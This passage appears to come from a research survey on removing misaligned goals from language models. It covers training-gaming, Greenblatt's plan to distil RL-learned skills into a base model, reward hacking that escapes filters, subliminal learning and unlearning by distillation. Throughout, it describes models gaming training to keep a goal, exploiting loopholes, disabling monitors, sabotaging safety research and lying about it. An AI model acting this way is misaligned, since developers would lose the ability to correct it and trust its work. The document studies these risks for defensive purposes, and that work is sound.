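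Retraining might also fail to remove a goal for a reason that does not apply to a persona. A model that understood it was in training could give harmless answers to keep its goal, which is called training-gaming. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* treats the original *Sleeper Agents* result as some evidence that a goal could survive this way. The evidence is indirect, because a model that repeats a fixed phrase when the prompt contains a tag is not pursuing a goal.

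A more direct experiment would take a model that had learned reward hacking through RL, retrain it on harmless chats, and return it to its coding environment with the original loophole closed. If retraining had only changed the model's persona in conversation, the model might look for another loophole or try to disable the monitor. If retraining had removed the goal behind the reward hacking, the model should solve the problem properly or report that it could not, even when a new loophole was available.

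## Distilling skills learned by reinforcement learning into the base model

In *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes discarding the weights that the harmful training produced, whereas retraining on harmless data adjusts them. Developers would use the RL-trained model only to write examples, select those that show its skills without its bad behaviour, and train the original base model to imitate them.

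The plan depends on four assumptions. The base model must not already pursue a harmful goal consistently across situations. Clean examples must be able to demonstrate the skills. Imitation must require much less training than the original RL. And a model trained on these examples must not acquire the bad disposition anyway. Greenblatt rates such techniques as only mildly to moderately promising, and he raises the main objections himself.

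### The starting model and the cost of imitation

Greenblatt thinks the first assumption holds for base models not much more powerful than those of 2025. It could fail if future models reason in internal vectors instead of words, because misalignment might then arise during training that more closely resembles pretraining. A base model without a consistent goal can still contain a malicious persona that later training strengthens, as happens in emergent misalignment.

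On cost, the most direct test is Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then distilled the result back into the same base model. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's score for each token the student writes takes the place of RL's single reward for the whole solution:

score = log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t).

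The base model reached its teacher's accuracy on AIME in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less computing power.

Greenblatt's plan may not save as much compute, because the student has to imitate finished examples that developers can inspect first. Thinking Machines Lab extrapolates that raising a student to about 70% on AIME 2024 this way would take 2 million prompts and roughly as much compute as RL, but its student was learning from a different, larger model. Copying what a model learned from RL back into its own base should be easier, and in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, 100 problems were enough.

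### Bad examples that pass the filter

Greenblatt's main example is a model that needed RL environments full of loopholes to become capable. Its developers fear that exploiting the loopholes taught it to scheme, or secretly work against them. They might not have been able to filter out this reward hacking during RL, because solutions that partly cheat can still teach useful skills and because RL reinforces whatever gets past the filter. *Steering RL Training* reports that screening out hacks during RL worked well with a perfectly accurate monitor, but less accurate monitors tended to hurt coding performance.

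After RL, developers can choose a set of tasks, train the model not to hack on them, collect its solutions, and discard any that still contain hacks. The model might still be a schemer, but these solutions would no longer demonstrate or reward the hacking that made it one.

Some bad examples could be too subtle to catch. A scheming model might sabotage safety research in ways that reviewers miss, and developers might need to include its safety research in the training data to preserve that skill. The model could also plant misleading examples.

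Even a few reward-hacking examples that a filter misses can have a large effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes distillation on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2%, or roughly 190, showed reward hacking. Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight into RL, but hacking during RL was much more common when models were first distilled on this data. If a model hacks in 20% of its solutions, a filter that catches 95% of the hacks would still leave about 1.2% hacks in the remaining data.

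Filtering by outcome can fail even when every label is correct, because the reasoning behind a clean final answer can still teach reward hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout used a form of context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce without a prompt what it wrote with one. Reward hacking could still increase, even though the outcomes in the training data were perfectly labelled. In an analysis added to the post, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests.

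Greenblatt suggests that distillation itself could expose hidden sabotage. The student starts out too weak to understand the sabotage and ends up able to reproduce it. In between, it may understand the sabotage in an example before it has become a schemer that would lie about it. Developers could question the student during that period, which might be easier to find if they left the most suspicious examples until late in training.

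### How harmless text can pass on a disposition

Even harmless examples may contain enough information about the teacher for training to rebuild a similar internal structure in the student. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an extreme case, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment: a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and another copy of the model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

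Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about models that share their starting weights. In a simplified version, the student has weights θ_0 and the teacher has weights θ_0 + δ. If δ is small, their outputs on the training prompts differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with δ is

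η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. In Greenblatt's plan the student is the base model, so δ is the weight difference that later training produced. The student may not acquire all of δ, because any part that doesn't affect the training outputs contributes nothing to the step.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter. The effect also depended on context. In one experiment, a preference for wolves appeared in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

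However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced subliminal learning in a small model while training all the weights. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control. Only 19% did when the models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, and the effect was usually much smaller. Distilling an RL-trained model into its own base is close to the same-model case, where the risk seems greatest.

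*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that most of these studies give the teacher its trait through a prompt or steering vector rather than training. It also found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly over further rounds of distillation.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers to make misaligned teachers, then used them to teach the original model on harmless prompts. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The table shows the students' rates.

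| Method | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

With the varied prompts, students became misaligned even though the researchers had removed misaligned responses from the text they imitated. Removing such responses during on-policy distillation did not lower the final rate of misalignment either. The choice of prompts mattered much more. When students imitated the teacher's text, they acquired about a quarter of the misalignment that fine-tuning had added if the prompts were about mathematics, compared with two thirds if the prompts were varied. This supports Greenblatt's idea of choosing the examples carefully, but a general assistant or agent would need examples from many more subjects.

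Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a disposition closer to goal-directed behaviour. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when pursuing an operational objective, and another to avoid such risks. They then had both versions answer ordinary science and reasoning questions, and trained student models from other families on the correct answers. One student, Qwen2.5-7B, avoided harm in 31% of test scenarios after training on the harm-accepting version's answers and in 59% after training on the harm-avoiding version's.

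The other teacher would have written something different at only about 2% of the tokens. Excluding these tokens from training narrowed the gap from 28 percentage points to 20. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap. Preference training afterwards made the students more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified model.

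Another test repeatedly blocked the legitimate way to finish a task. Students of the harm-accepting teacher turned more often to a tool with an openly harmful name, though the results were less consistent when the tool had a harmless name. Transfer from a Mistral teacher was also weaker, and almost absent in one of its students.

These teachers acquired their dispositions through training other than RL, so the size of the effect after RL is uncertain. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes teachers that had become skilled at exploiting loopholes. Fine-tuning students on data from these teachers made the students cheat more, but visible examples of cheating in the data may explain that result.

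### Distillation as a way to remove knowledge

The experiment closest to Greenblatt's proposal removes abilities instead of dispositions. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly in both languages.

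When trained on Korean text for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did. A model that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division. Matching a clean model's behaviour was therefore not enough to remove an ability from weights that had already learned it, which supports starting again from different weights.

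Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues also tried three ordinary unlearning methods, which suppress an ability but leave it easy to relearn. Distilling the suppressed model into a randomly initialised one made relearning much slower, though the result depended on how well the ability had been suppressed. In arithmetic, the teacher from the method with the weakest result had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

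Starting from random weights is expensive, so their main method, UNDO, only damages the suppressed model before distillation repairs it:

θ_student = (1−α)θ_suppressed + αβN.

N is a set of random weights, α controls the damage and β scales the noise. This resembles weight interpolation with noise in place of the earlier checkpoint. A larger α slowed relearning, but the repair required more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% as much computing power as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

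A disposition may be harder to leave behind in distillation than knowledge of Korean. A new model needs a great deal of text to learn a language, but a tendency to please the grader, like a bad persona, may be easy to specify. Greenblatt's student model would also start from a base model rather than random weights, and the base model may already contain that tendency.

### A range of agents or a single schemer

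Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that the student would imitate a schemer without becoming one. The student might predict how a range of possible agents would behave and act like a different one each time. These agents would all fit the examples but could behave differently elsewhere, and some would scheme clumsily. If 2% of them made an obvious attempt, 200 independent trials would reveal at least one about 98% of the time, whereas the same trials might reveal nothing if the model were a single careful schemer. A schemer that the student was only predicting also couldn't control the model's activations, and might not be able to control how the model generalises from further training.

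But the student may copy its teacher so closely that it confidently predicts one agent's behaviour, including that agent's plans for rare situations. On-policy distillation makes this more likely because its objective favours the teacher's specific behaviour over a range of alternatives. Thinking Machines Lab found that training a student on 5,120 sampled responses to a single calculus problem nearly reproduced the teacher's performance on AIME. A student can therefore learn much of what its teacher would do elsewhere from very narrow data, at least within mathematics.

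If the student predicts a range of agents, developers could train it to imitate people or a trusted weaker model, then use a little RL to restore its full skill. This RL might also bring back the schemer, because it reinforces whichever behaviour succeeds most. Suppose the student acts like the schemer 1% of the time, and the schemer succeeds at 90% of tasks while the other agents succeed at 60%. If each round of RL multiplied every agent's share by its success rate and rescaled the shares to total 100%, the schemer would make up more than half of the student's behaviour after 12 rounds.

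Greenblatt suggests labelling the strong model's examples "Potentially misaligned AI" and the trusted examples "Fully aligned AI", then applying RL only under the second label. This would work if the skills carried over from one label to the other but the scheming did not. The method also deliberately ties bad behaviour to a cue, much like the data mixtures that caused conditional misalignment.

More fundamentally, the plan could fail if training tends to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, whatever examples it learns from. Greenblatt thinks this case might be hopeless. Olmo 3's instrumental reasoning fell during RLVR, so such reasoning does not always increase with capability. But Greenblatt is concerned with models that could do much of an AI developer's work, and Olmo 3 is weak evidence about those.

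### The capability cost compared with averaging

Distillation can preserve a narrow skill better than averaging does. The base model in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment fully recovered its teacher's accuracy, whereas merging reasoning models with chat models has typically lowered accuracy by around 10%. However, distillation takes more computing power than averaging, and developers have to find examples of every skill they want to keep.

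Too little distillation can also weaken general ability. When Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%. They suspect this happened because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model had seen in pretraining. Training a model to imitate finished text can also make it less capable. Thinking Machines Lab found that Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions even when it trained on its own responses.

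In distillation, a student model that matches its teacher's probabilities copies the teacher's overconfidence and narrow range of solutions along with its accuracy. Averaging the teacher's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint can restore some calibration and variety directly, whereas distillation would need training examples chosen or altered to teach them.
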